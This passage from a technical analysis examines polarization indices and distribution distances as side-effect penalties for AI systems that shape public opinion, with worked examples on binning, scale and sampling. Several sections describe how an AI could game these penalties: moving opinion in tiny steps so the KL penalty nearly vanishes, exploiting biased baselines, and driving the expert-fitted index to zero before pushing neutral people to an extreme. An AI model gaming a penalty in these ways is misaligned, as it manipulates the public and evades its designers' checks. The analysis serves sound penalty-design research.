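| Split S | 0.250 | 4% | 53% | 43% |
| Collapse C | 0.230 | 14% | 57% | 28% |

The total is nearly the same for M and S, but its parts differ. A designer could weight each part separately, for instance giving the mean a high weight to protect majorities. S and C would still look alike, because the formula squares the change in spread. To tell them apart, the designer would have to check whether the standard deviation rose or fell.

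### Shifting opinion in small steps

The stepwise baseline resets with every action, so a system might lower its total penalty by shifting opinion gradually. Whether this works depends on whether the penalty's measure satisfies the *triangle inequality*, under which the direct distance between two distributions is never greater than the total distance of a route through others.

Wasserstein distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but KL divergence does not. If an AI moves opinion from B to M in ten equal steps, the Wasserstein-1 penalties are 0.0175 each and still add up to 0.175. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the penalty for each of the ten steps is about a hundredth of the penalty for the full shift. The total falls from 0.28 to 0.028, and with a hundred steps it would be 0.0028, so a system that moved opinion slowly enough could reverse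 the majority with almost no penalty.

Jensen–Shannon divergence also violates the triangle inequality, but its square root satisfies it, as *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes. The order-2 Wasserstein distance satisfies it too, but its square, which the split into mean, spread and shape requires, does not. If everyone moves by 0.2 at once, the squared distance is 0.04, but if they make the same shift in ten steps of 0.02, the squared distances add up to 0.004.

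The triangle inequality also limits the error caused by a poorly estimated baseline. If the estimate is 0.02 away from the true baseline in Wasserstein-1 distance, the penalty can be wrong by at most 0.02. KL divergence has no such bound, since wrongly recording one baseline position as empty can make the divergence infinite.

### Learning, events and ordinary discussion

When the baseline leaves out the effect of people changing one another's minds, a distance penalty wrongly attributes the resulting shifts to the AI, as it does with shifts caused by wars and crises. Ang and Soh (2025), in *Evaluating Policy Effects through Opinion Dynamics and Network Sampling*, model a population that discusses a new policy before being surveyed. In one version, people belong to separate groups and everyone adopts the average opinion of their group. With r people in each group, the standard deviation shrinks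 by a factor of √r.

For a bell-shaped distribution with B's standard deviation of 0.253, discussion in groups of four would halve the spread without any AI involvement. The resulting order-2 distance of 0.127 is more than half the distance for C. If the baseline were opinion before deployment, the system could reduce its penalty by causing disagreement among friends. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports this kind of interference in simple simulated environments, where agents penalized for departures from the starting state acted to stop changes they had not caused.

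A baseline without the AI would remove the incentive, but it is much easier to obtain in a simulation than in a real country. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, runs a copy of the starting state forward with no actions by the agent. Because chance affects the result, the paper uses the whole range of possible outcomes as its baseline rather than a single outcome. Researchers cannot run a copy of a country without the AI, and members of a control group will still talk to people who use it, which makes the AI's effect look smaller than it is.

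The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects, because an argument from a chatbot may change someone's mind only weeks later, after the comparison for that step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* deals with this by projecting forward what happens with and without the latest action, then comparing the projections. For opinions, this would require a reliable model of how persuasion spreads.

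Even a perfect baseline of this kind penalizes the AI for what people learn from it. To exempt learning, the designer has to decide in advance which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues do this with "safe shifts", changes in preferences that the designer is willing to trust, such as those that would occur naturally. They penalize departures from these shifts instead of from past preferences. For a chatbot that discusses policy, the safe shift could be the change in opinions during a deliberative poll on the same issue. The chatbot could then inform people without penalty as long as they ended up with roughly the same spread of opinions as the poll's participants.

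Carroll and colleagues measure departures from safe preferences by how much more engaging the recommended items are under the changed preferences than under the safe ones. That suits their concern about recommenders that make users easier to satisfy. But even a large change in preferences adds nothing to the penalty if it leaves the recommended items equally engaging.

### Adding a direction or a polarization term

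*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that a measure of deviation should distinguish harmful side effects from neutral and beneficial ones. Neither KL divergence nor the Wasserstein distance does this for opinions, and adding a second distance doesn't help much. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with people's by averaging Wasserstein-1 with the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the running example, this average is 0.22 for M, 0.32 for S and 0.33 for C, so a split and a collapse still receive nearly the same penalty.

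Keeping the signs of the differences in cumulative shares is a simple way to include direction. Wasserstein-1 then splits into movement up the scale, towards support, and movement down.

| | Up | Down | Total (Wasserstein-1) | Net (change in mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror M | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Split S | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Collapse C | 0.138 | 0.050 | 0.188 | 0.088 |

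In M, all the net flow is upwards, which statisticians call *first-order stochastic dominance*. S and C have flows in both directions, so neither dominates B. If the designer adds the size of the net movement to the total, the penalty becomes 0.350 for M, 0.250 for S and 0.275 for C, so M, which reverses the majority, now has the largest penalty. This wouldn't help with the 51-to-49 referendum, where the net movement is also only 0.004. A designer worried about close votes would need a separate term for the share of people on each side.

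A designer worried about conflict would naturally add a polarization index. One version adds any increase in variance to Wasserstein-1 and ignores decreases. The penalty for S then becomes 0.325, while the penalties for M and C stay at 0.175 and 0.188. A version that also subtracts decreases would lower the penalty for consensus, which might bring back the incentive to push people towards agreement.

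Whether the system gains by moderating people's opinions depends on the weight of the variance term relative to the Wasserstein-1 term. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving one person a short way towards the mean lowers the variance by at most twice the resulting Wasserstein-1 distance. If the weight is below one half, the reduction in variance therefore never offsets the penalty for the movement. If the weight is slightly above one half, the system gains by moderating a tiny minority at the far end of the scale from everyone else. If it is above 2, the system also gains by moving two equal groups from opposite ends of the scale to the midpoint.

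The Esteban–Ray index has no safe weight of this kind. Splitting the camps at 0.2 and 0.8 by 0.01, as before, lowers the index by 0.074 while moving opinions by only 0.005 on average. The split lowers the combined penalty if the index has at least 7 percent of the weight of Wasserstein-1, and narrower splits would do so at even lower weights. Counting only increases in the index removes the direct reward for splitting camps, but an AI could still split them to hide a real widening of the gap.

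## Calculation: how binning, opinion scale and sample size change each index

The values for B, M, S and C so far assume five bins, equal gaps between neighboring positions and exact knowledge of everyone's opinion. In practice, someone has to choose the bins and assign numbers to them, and the percentages come from a sample. These choices can change which shift receives the larger penalty, even though they don't change anyone's opinion.

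### Merging five positions into three

Suppose a survey offers only "against", "neutral" and "in favor", scored 0, 0.5 and 1. The baseline B becomes 50, 30 and 20 percent, the split S becomes 50, 5 and 45, and the collapse C becomes 5, 90 and 5. The table gives each index with five bins and then with three. The last column shows how many times larger a change penalty is for S than for C.

| Index | B | S | C | Penalty for S relative to C |
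|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.39 → 1.03 | 1.39 → 0.86 | 0.39 → 0.39 | 0 → 0.3 |
| Variance | 0.064 → 0.153 | 0.189 → 0.237 | 0.006 → 0.025 | 2.2 → 0.7 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | 0.067 → 0.145 | 0.137 → 0.226 | 0.022 → 0.043 | 1.6 → 0.8 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.45 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.95 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 1.1 → 0.4 |

Merging discards the diversity among opponents and among supporters, which lowers entropy by 0.36 nats in B and 0.54 in S. The shift from B to S, which incurred no entropy penalty before merging, now counts as a loss of diversity and reduces the reward by 1.7 units at a weight of 10.

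The result reverses if the researcher keeps the two extremes separate and merges the three positions between them. B becomes 10, 85 and 5 percent, and S becomes 40, 30 and 30 percent. The entropy is then 0.52 for B and 1.09 for S, so the same shift looks like a large gain in diversity.

The other three indices penalized S more than C with five bins, but penalize C more with three. This is mostly because B now looks more polarized. Its mild opponents, 40 percent of the population, share a position with the firm ones at the end of the scale. B's bimodality coefficient passes the 5/9 threshold, although its distribution of 50, 30 and 20 percent has only one peak. Placing the three answers closer together, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, would divide all the variances by four and halve the Esteban–Ray values, but the last column would stay the same.

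The three bins also hide any shift between mild and firm opinions. If an AI moved every mild opponent and mild supporter in B to the nearest end of the scale, the true variance would rise from 0.064 to 0.153, but every index based on the three bins would stay the same.

### Merging and the two distances

| Distance from B | M | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.280 → 0.275 | 0.864 → 0.275 | 0.830 → 0.804 |
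| Wasserstein-1 | 0.175 → 0.300 | 0.200 → 0.125 | 0.188 → 0.300 |

Merging can never raise the KL divergence, because the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(fine bins) = KL(merged bins) + Σ (current share in merged bin) × (KL within that bin)

The second part compares how people are distributed inside each merged bin now and in the baseline. It is a weighted average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. Merging the bins removes it from the penalty. For S it is 0.59, about two thirds of the total, because most of the change from B to S is from mild to firm opinions. For M it is close to zero. With three bins, a KL penalty can therefore no longer distinguish a reversed majority from a split population. Finer bins would never give a smaller penalty, so a designer knows that any error from merging makes the penalty too low.

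Binning can raise or lower Wasserstein distance. S had the largest distance of the three before binning and has the smallest after it. If a researcher records everyone in a bin at its midpoint, nobody's recorded position is off by more than half the bin's width. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two distributions is then off by at most one bin width, half from each distribution. This limit is about 0.01 on a 101-point slider. With five equal bins it is 0.2, which is as large as the distances in the running example, so the limit is of little use on a typical survey question.

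### Bandwidth in place of bins

In the continuous version of the Esteban–Ray index, the *bandwidth*, or width of the small bell curves used to estimate the density, acts like a bin width. For two camps at 0.2 and 0.8 and α = 1, the index is 0.60 with a bandwidth of 0.10 and 1.20 with a bandwidth of 0.05. If everyone in each camp holds exactly the same opinion, each further halving of the bandwidth doubles the index, without limit.

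Survey answers always cluster on a few points in this way. The bandwidth also affects comparisons. With a very narrow bandwidth, S's score is about 2.05 times B's, as it is under the discrete formula. With a bandwidth of 0.25, equal to the gap between neighboring positions, neighbors count partly as one group and the ratio falls to 1.4.

### Two populations that change places

Unequal gaps between positions on the opinion scale can reverse a comparison between two populations even when the bins stay the same. Population X has half its people at position 2 and half at position 4. Population Y has 25 percent at position 1, 50 percent at 3 and 25 percent at 5. With equal gaps, the five positions are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An alternative scale puts them at 0, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, assuming that a mild opponent is nearly as far from neutral as a firm one.

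| Index | X, equal gaps | Y, equal gaps | X, unequal gaps | Y, unequal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.2025 | 0.125 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 1.04 |

Y has twice the variance of X on the first scale, but X has 1.6 times the variance of Y on the second. The Esteban–Ray index is equal for X and Y on the first scale and clearly higher for X on the second.

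The bimodality coefficients of X and Y are the same on both scales, but only because X has two opinions and Y is symmetrical. Stretching the whole scale never changes the coefficient, although unequal gaps can. B's coefficient, for example, rises from 0.45 on the first scale to 0.71 on the second.

Wasserstein distance adds up the flow across each gap multiplied by the gap's width. On the second scale the distance from B is 0.275 for M, 0.140 for S and 0.278 for C. S has the smallest distance, as it did after merging, because the two changes are similar. Merging two neighboring positions sets the gap between them to zero, and the second scale shrinks that gap most of the way to zero.

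### How unequal the gaps really are

Whether such reversals matter depends on how people use response scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Participants then used sliders to place each number on a line, showing how far apart they had meant the answers to be. The paper measures how unequal the gaps are by dividing their standard deviation by its largest possible value, so 0 means equal gaps and 1 means a single gap takes up the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was 0.174 after adjustments for effort and for people who said they had meant equal gaps. Sliders left in random positions would average about 0.3.

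By the same formula, the second scale for X and Y scores 0.46, far above that average. The least unequal scale on which their variances are equal scores 0.24. So a typical respondent's scale would not reverse this comparison, but it could change the size of the difference considerably. At 0.174, the variance of Y could be from 1.2 to 4.1 times that of X on a symmetrical scale, depending on whether the inner or the outer gaps are wider. Kaiser and Lepinteur found a similar pattern when they recalculated published results on well-being. The direction of the effects of income and unemployment was fairly robust to unequal gaps, but their relative size was not. Relative sizes matter for a penalty because the system weighs the penalty for each shift against its reward.

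Answers in words may be less evenly spaced than numbers. *A New Degree of Freedom for Opinion Dynamics Models* (Carpentras, Dinkelberg and Quayle, 2020) cites a YouGov survey in which people rated common expressions from 0 to 10. "Very bad" averaged 1.76, "bad" 2.60, "good" 6.92 and "very good" 7.90. "Very bad" and "bad" are less than 1 point apart, as are "good" and "very good", while "bad" and "good" are 4.3 points apart. If we rescale these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and use them for X and Y, the twofold difference in variance between the two populations practically vanishes, because the variance of X is 0.124 and that of Y is at least 0.125 wherever the neutral answer lies.

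These ratings are also lopsided, and an index such as the variance gives B and its mirror M the same value only if the scale is symmetrical. With the YouGov ratings and neutral at 5, the variance is 0.096 for B and 0.091 for M, so a level penalty would slightly favor M, the population in which supporters lead. The choice of answer labels would therefore have introduced a mild political bias into the system. The ratings measure praise and blame rather than policy positions, so the exact numbers may not apply to policy positions.

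### Indices that ignore the scale

Some researchers argue against ever calculating a variance from ordinal answers. Jenkins (2020), in *Comparing distributions of ordinal data*, calls the standard deviation inappropriate for life satisfaction scores because it is calculated from the mean, which depends on the numbers assigned to the answers. The alternative is an index that stays the same however the answers are numbered, as long as their order is preserved.

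Entropy, Simpson diversity, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence all qualify, but they ignore the order as well. Economists have designed indices that use the order and nothing else. One family, by Bénédicte Apouey, compares the cumulative share Fᵢ at each position with one half. With k positions,

A = 1 − (2^e / (k − 1)) Σ |Fᵢ − ½|^e

where the sum leaves out the last position and the exponent e is a positive number that the researcher chooses. A is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when half the population is at each end.

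Such an index doesn't require assigning numbers to the positions, but it does not settle whether X or Y is more polarized. X scores 0.5 for every e, while Y scores 0.29 at e = 0.5, 0.5 at e = 1 and 0.75 at e = 2. The ranking now depends on the choice of exponent instead of the choice of scale. The number of answer options also matters, because every gap between neighboring options counts equally, however close their meanings. At e = 1, A is Lee and Sobel's order-1 index on a scale with equal gaps.

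An index can also be independent of the scale without measuring polarization. Jenkins describes another family of indices, by Cowell and Flachaire, whose values also stay the same under every relabelling of the answers. These indices are higher for a population spread evenly over all the answers than for one divided between the two ends.

### An ordering that holds on every scale

The economists Allison and Foster (2004) took another route. Instead of choosing one scale, they asked when one distribution is more spread out than another on all of them. Abul Naga, Stapenhurst and Yalonetzky (2024), in *Inferring Inequality*, state the conditions for a distribution G to be a *median-preserving spread* of a distribution F:

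- Both have the same median position.
- At every position below the median, the cumulative share is higher in G than in F.
- At the median and every position above it, except the last, the cumulative share is lower in G than in F.

In other words, G has more people far from the median on both sides. The reason this works on every scale is easiest to see for the average distance from the median. Everyone on the smaller side of a gap has to cross it to reach the median, so

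average distance = Σ (width of gap) × (share of people on the smaller side of the gap)

If G has more people on the smaller side of every gap, its average distance is larger whatever the widths are.

The cumulative percentages up to the fourth position are 10, 50, 80 and 95 for B, and 40, 50, 55 and 70 for S. Exactly half of each population is at or below position 2, so both have a median there. S has a higher cumulative percentage than B at position 1, the same at position 2, and a lower one at positions 3 and 4, so it meets the weak form of the conditions, which allows ties. B is more spread out than C in the same sense. A designer can therefore say that S is more dispersed about the median than B, and that C is less dispersed than B, without defending any particular numbers.

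X and Y must fail the test because the average distance from the median is larger in Y when the two outer gaps add up to more than half the scale, and larger in X when they add up to less. B and M also fail. The test cannot rank many pairs of distributions, including every pair with different medians, so it cannot set the size of a penalty, but it could be used to check one. If a variance penalty counts a shift as a move towards consensus but the test cannot rank the two distributions, the result may be due to the scale.

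Sampling error can produce a false ordering, so Abul Naga and colleagues developed significance tests. The simplest divides each required difference by its standard error and takes the smallest result. They illustrate it with survey answers about happiness in the United States. In 1972, 218 of 1,606 people chose the lowest of three answers, 789 the middle and 599 the highest. In 2002, the corresponding counts were 154, 765 and 450 of 1,369 people. Happiness was more spread out in the 1972 sample, and the smallest standardized difference is 1.91. This exceeds the usual one-sided 5 percent threshold of 1.64, but not the 1 percent threshold of 2.33. In simulations, the simple test did about as well as more elaborate ones unless samples were very small or very unequal in size.

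### Rescaled opinions in simulation models

A designer who wants a baseline without the AI may have to simulate one, in which case the opinion scale affects both the baseline and the index. Carpentras and colleagues tested this with a model by Hegselmann and Krause in which each person repeatedly adopts the average opinion of everyone whose opinion is within a certain distance of their own. They transformed the opinions of 10,000 simulated people with an order-preserving function (a square, a square root, an exponential or a logarithm), ran the model and converted the results back.

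The final average depended on the opinion scale. The common transformations moved it by up to about 5 percent, while raising opinions to the tenth power moved it from 0.5 to 0.76. Higher powers would move it closer to 1, but according to the paper, researchers are unlikely to consider anything as extreme as the hundredth power.

A more realistic test compared two codings of the same six answers, from "very good" to "very bad". One used the numbers 1 to 6 and the other used the YouGov ratings, both rescaled to the same range. Over many random starting distributions, the final average fell between the same two answers with both codings in about 78 percent of cases. How often the codings led to the same number of final opinion groups depended on how far apart people's opinions could be for them to still influence each other.

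| Distance within which people influence each other | Same number of groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.15 | 0% |

In models where people listen only to those with similar opinions, the way answers are coded could change the number of camps in the baseline for a polarization penalty. Models in which people copy one another's opinions do not have this problem, because copying involves no arithmetic.

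*The Sensitivity of the Deffuant Model to Measurement Error* (Carpentras and Quayle, 2021) compares the effects of unequal gaps between scale points, coarse bins and random error. In the Deffuant model, two people meet at random and move closer together if their opinions are not too far apart. The paper measures each prediction's error, from 0 to 100 percent, against a prediction from an error-free 101-point scale. Chance alone produces an error of about 5 percent.

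The number of bins had little effect on prediction error as long as there were at least four. The error was 12 percent with three bins and 34 percent with two. Random error in people's answers raised it to at most 40 percent, and very unequal gaps between points on the scale raised it to over 80 percent. To estimate how much these gaps might realistically differ, the paper built two scales of trust in science from the same international survey. Each scale used three questions, one of which appeared in both. The difference in their gaps was enough to produce an average prediction error of 18 percent.

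The finding that four bins are enough for predicting people's opinions does not extend to an index of the resulting distribution. Entropy, for example, depends on the choice of bins even when every prediction is perfect.

### Small samples

Estimated entropy is too low on average. Random sampling makes some bins look fuller and others emptier than they are, and an uneven distribution has lower entropy. With k occupied bins and n people, the shortfall is roughly

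(k − 1) / (2n)

Entropy is underestimated by only 0.02 nats with five bins and 100 people, but by 0.05 with a 101-point slider and 1,000 people. If a designer estimates the baseline from the slider survey and the current distribution from a million users, a change penalty starts out at 0.05 even though opinions haven't changed. The system can then reduce its penalty by making opinions slightly less diverse, until their entropy matches the underestimated baseline.

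Variance, Simpson diversity and Apouey's index at e = 2 are also too low, but only by the factor (n − 1)/n, so multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias exactly.

Distances have the opposite problem, because two samples from the same population differ by chance. For two samples of 100 people from B, the Wasserstein-1 distance and the KL divergence both average about 0.04. With 1,000 people in each sample, the Wasserstein-1 distance averages 0.013 and the KL divergence 0.004. These averages are small compared with the distances for M, S and C, but not compared with the small steps in which an AI might shift opinion.

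KL divergence also becomes infinite when the baseline sample misses a position that someone now holds. B's firm supporters make up 5 percent of the population, so a sample of 100 has a 0.6 percent chance of missing them all. An opinion that one person in a thousand holds is missing from 37 percent of samples of 1,000. Researchers often avoid the problem by adding a small number of imaginary people to every bin, but the penalty then depends on that number. Suppose a baseline sample of 1,000 contains no firm supporters and 5 percent of people are firm supporters now. This position contributes 0.20 to the divergence if the researcher adds one person per bin, 0.23 with half a person and 0.43 with a hundredth of a person.

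The bimodality coefficient tends to be too high in small samples from a bell-shaped population. Chance skew adds to the squared skewness, and small samples understate kurtosis because they contain few extreme opinions. The population formula gives an average of about 0.45 with 20 people and 0.36 with 100, when the true value is 1/3. The sample version that Pfister and colleagues set out lowers the average for 20 people to about 0.35. But it overcorrects when people are evenly split between two opinions, giving 0.77 with 20 people and 0.95 with 100, when the population value is 1.

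### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

People also misread questions, answer carelessly or would answer differently on another day. A larger sample does not correct this. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined 1,299 survey questions to place 1.14 million people on common political scales. Error in estimating each person's position accounted for 35 to 40 percent of the raw variance within countries. The error was larger where people had answered fewer questions, so countries with short questionnaires looked more divided.

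Such errors make two camps harder to detect and make opinion look more dispersed. Suppose a population consists of two equal camps, with full agreement inside each, and bell-shaped errors make up 37.5 percent of the measured variance. The measured variance is then 1.6 times the true variance, and the bimodality coefficient falls from 1 to 0.45, below the 5/9 threshold.

Surveys of the same country also gave different results. Ibrahim and colleagues found gaps of up to 0.69 standard deviations between survey programs, but only 0.05 to 0.11 between successive rounds of a program that repeated its questions. After they removed these differences, Czechia fell from fourth to twenty-ninth in the ranking of countries by spread. A designer who took the baseline from one survey and the current distribution from another could easily mistake the change of questionnaire for an effect of the AI. A change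 in the software that classifies people's opinions from their posts could cause the same mistake.

### Sensitivity of each index

| Index | Bins | Opinion scale | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Merging can reverse which of S and C has the larger penalty | Unequal gaps can reverse comparisons | Slightly too low, with an exact correction |
| Bimodality coefficient | Merging lifts B above 5/9 | Same under linear rescaling, but unequal gaps lift B above 5/9 | Too high for bell-shaped opinion |
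| Esteban–Ray | Merging pools groups; the continuous version depends on bandwidth | Unequal gaps can turn a tie into a clear lead | Little bias in the discrete version; the usual bandwidth narrows as the sample grows |
| Entropy and Simpson diversity | S can count as a gain, a loss or no change | None | Both too low; exact correction for Simpson only |
| Apouey's index | Depends on the number of answer options | None, but counts every gap as equal | Slightly too low at e = 2, with an exact correction |
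| KL divergence | Merging can only lower it | None | Above zero without any change; infinite if the baseline sample misses an occupied position |
| Wasserstein-1 | Wrong by at most one bin width | Changes in proportion to the gaps | Above zero without any change |

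## Expert ratings and survey data: where the indices disagree

The formulas show which opinion distributions score high on each index, but not which index best matches what people mean by polarization. *Divided perceptions of risk?*, which presents an online tool for studying polarization, notes that researchers often use the measures interchangeably. Ratings by polarization researchers, and surveys analyzed in more than one way, show how much the choice of index can matter.

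### Sixty researchers and fifteen histograms

Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, invited 294 researchers who had recently published papers on polarization to a survey, and 60 took part, 47 of them political scientists. Each participant rated 15 histograms from 0 (not at all polarized) to 100 (completely polarized). Each histogram showed 100 opinions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

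Three examples fixed the ends of the rating scale. Full agreement counted as 0, whether at neutral or at one extreme, and an even split between the two extremes counted as 100. The analysis left out two people who had probably misunderstood the task. One rated every histogram between 0 and 4, and the other's ratings ran opposite to almost everyone else's.

The experts also described how they had judged the histograms. Of the 44 who gave usable answers, 77 percent mentioned people clustering into groups, 43 percent mentioned extreme positions, and 39 percent mentioned the distance between opinions. Only 16 percent mentioned groups of similar size.

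### The index fitted to the ratings

Koudenburg and colleagues then looked for a formula that would predict the average ratings. Every pair of people contributes an amount that depends on their two positions, numbered 1 to 5:

P = 1.07 × f(2,4) + 1.35 × f(1,4 or 2,5) + 1.98 × f(1,5)

Here f is the percentage of all pairs that consist of people at those positions. The last weight has to be 1.98 for an even split between the extremes to score 100, and the other two come from a regression. Only pairs of people on opposite sides of neutral add to the score. Apart from a small correction for pairing people with themselves, this is Rao's quadratic entropy with distances from expert ratings instead of an opinion scale.

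Two of the 15 histograms show how much these distances matter. In the first, the percentages from position 1 to 5 are 40, 11, 28, 19 and 2, with large groups of firm opponents and neutral people. In the second, they are 7, 38, 8, 37 and 10, with two moderate camps on opposite sides. The fitted index is 29 for the first and 51 for the second. The variance is instead slightly higher for the first, at 38 percent of its maximum compared with 36 percent for the second, because it counts the distance between firm opponents and neutral people. The Esteban–Ray index at α = 0.8 is also slightly higher for the first.

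As a penalty, the fitted index has one clear advantage over Esteban–Ray. It can never fall when someone moves away from neutral, because the move never lowers that person's contribution to any pair. In a population with half its people at position 2 and half at position 4, moving half of each camp to the nearest extreme lowers the Esteban–Ray index at α = 1, as shown earlier, but raises the fitted index from 54 to 73.

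Its main flaw is that it equals zero whenever one side of the scale is empty. In an example from Aranda and colleagues, 10 percent of a population is neutral, 40 percent is mildly in favor and 50 percent is firmly in favor. Although these people don't all agree, the index is zero, the same as if they did.

An AI could exploit this under a level penalty. From baseline B, it could bring the index to zero by moving the 20 percent who are supporters to neutral, which takes an average movement of only 0.06 per person, compared with 0.21 to make everyone neutral. It could then turn all the neutral people into firm opponents, and the penalty would still be zero.

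The evidence for ignoring disagreement between people on the same side is also weaker than it looks. Koudenburg and colleagues ran a second regression in which pairs on the same side could have any weight of zero or more, and those weights came out as exactly zero. But they acknowledge that the frequencies of some kinds of pairs were strongly correlated across the 15 histograms, which makes separate weights hard to estimate.

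The weight for mild opponents paired with mild supporters depends heavily on one histogram, which shows two moderate camps. Without that histogram, the weight drops from 1.07 to 0.63, and an even split between mild opponents and mild supporters would score 32 instead of 54.

### Van der Eijk's index and Tastle and Wierman's

The comparisons with expert ratings include two indices that political scientists and others designed for ordered answer scales. The standard deviation rises sharply if most people are near one end of the scale and a few are at the other, a weakness Cees van der Eijk (2001) wanted to avoid.

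His index cuts a histogram into horizontal layers. In the split distribution S, the percentages are 40, 10, 5, 15 and 30. The bottom layer contains 5 percent of the population at every position. The next contains 5 percent at every position except neutral, and the third contains 5 percent at positions 1, 4 and 5. The fourth contains 15 percent at each end, and the last contains the remaining 10 percent, all at position 1.

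Each layer gets an agreement score, which is 1 if the layer covers one position, lower if it covers several neighboring positions, and 0 if it covers the whole scale. Gaps lower the score further, down to −1 for a layer that covers only the two ends. The index averages these scores, weighted by the number of people in each layer, and converts the result to a polarization score from 0 to 1.

William Tastle and Mark Wierman (2007) based their measure, which they call *dissention*, on the logarithm used in entropy. But where entropy takes the logarithm of each share, dissention takes the logarithm of closeness to the mean opinion μ. On a scale from 0 to 1,

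D = −Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − μ|)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people are split evenly between the two ends of the scale. The table gives the new indices for the running example, with the variance for comparison. All four range from 0 to 100 in the table, and the last column shows how many times larger a change penalty is for S than for the collapse C.

| Index | B and M | S | C | Penalty for S relative to C |
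|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to expert ratings | 24.5 | 75.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Van der Eijk | 27.5 | 63.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Tastle and Wierman | 37.2 | 80.3 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Variance | 25.7 | 75.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

None of them distinguishes B from its mirror image M. The variance is very close to the expert-based index for these distributions, but the two disagree about the pair of histograms above.

### Agreement in rank and agreement in size

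Aranda and colleagues used the same ratings to test several indices, including their own MEC. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fifteen histograms make 105 pairs, so if there are no ties, τ determines how many pairs an index ranks differently from the experts.

| Index | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the opposite order |
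|---|---|---|
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0.8 | 0.89 | about 6 |
| MEC, α = 2 and β = 1.15 | 0.89 | about 6 |
| MEC, basic form | 0.77 | about 12 |
| Van der Eijk | 0.67 | about 17 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1.6 | 0.52 | about 25 |

Lee and Sobel's order-1 index is twice the basic MEC, so it ranks the histograms identically and would also score 0.77.

The two versions of Esteban–Ray use the same formula with different exponents, but one ties for first place and the other comes last. At α = 1.6, large groups dominate the index even when they are close together. B therefore scores higher than a population spread evenly over all five positions (0.033 against 0.030), because it has a big group of mild opponents next to a big neutral group. At α = 0.8 the even spread scores higher, as it does on the index fitted to the experts' ratings (46.5 against 24.5 for B).

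Koudenburg and colleagues had come to a different ordering by measuring how far each index was from the average rating. The typical error, a root mean square, was 7.6 points for their own index and 9.6 when they predicted each histogram from the other 14. For the other indices it was:

- 11.4 for Van der Eijk
- 14.3 for Esteban–Ray at α = 1, and 14.8 at α = 0.8
- 27.9 for the standard deviation

Van der Eijk's index therefore has a smaller error than Esteban–Ray but ranks the histograms less accurately. Much of the difference in error comes from units. Koudenburg and colleagues used the raw Esteban–Ray values from their software without rescaling them to run from 0 to 100. At α = 0, those values ranged from 61 to 190 for the 15 histograms, so the error was very large however well the index ranked them.

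A constant factor of this kind doesn't matter in a penalty, because the designer can adjust the weight, but the shape of the relationship does. As a percentage of its maximum, the standard deviation is 51 for B, 87 for S and 16 for C. The variance, its square, ranks every population the same way but is much closer to the expert-based index for all three. A rank correlation doesn't distinguish the two measures, but a system that weighs the penalty against its task reward would behave differently under each. A change penalty on the standard deviation is about the same for S and C, while one on the variance is twice as large for S.

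Studies of perceived polarization found a similar overlap between the standard deviation and the expert-based index. In *A Polarized Discourse* (2021), Koudenburg and Kashima asked participants to guess how ten randomly chosen Australians would answer a question. The two indices correlated at about 0.88 across three studies.

### Every distribution of 100 people

Fifteen histograms are a tiny sample of the possible shapes, so Aranda and colleagues also compared the indices on all 4,598,126 ways of distributing 100 people over five positions (2,299,726 if mirror images count once).

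Tastle and Wierman's dissention and the variance ordered about 96 percent of pairs the same way (τ = 0.916), so a designer would gain little by replacing one with the other. Esteban–Ray at α = 1.6 had a τ below 0.4 with most other indices, which means it ordered more than 30 percent of pairs the opposite way from each of them.

The expert-based index agreed only moderately with the others, with τ typically between 0.5 and 0.7. Its closest match was dissention, at 0.697. The zeros for one-sided populations can't explain much of the disagreement directly, because only 10,301 of the 4.6 million distributions have an empty side. But counting every distribution once understates how much those zeros matter in a penalty, because an AI system doesn't pick populations at random, and a level penalty would push it towards the distributions that score zero.

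### What agreement with the experts is worth

The ratings are good evidence against some choices. Esteban–Ray at α = 1.6 puts a quarter of the pairs in the opposite order from 58 specialists, so it is measuring something other than what they call polarization. But the ratings can't separate the leading candidates. Aranda and colleagues chose α = 2 and β = 1.15 by searching for the best match to these same ratings, and several other settings did equally well. Nobody has tested the chosen settings on new histograms.

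Some of the agreement also comes from the instructions. Koudenburg and colleagues defined polarization for the experts as the degree of dividedness and gave them the scores for full agreement and full division, so an expert who thought, like Lee and Sobel, that unanimous neutrality is more polarized than unanimous firm support could not express this. A plotting error also cut off the tallest bars in the histograms. In one, a bar meant to show 80 people showed only 44. The analysis used the percentages as drawn, and leaving this histogram out barely changed the weights.

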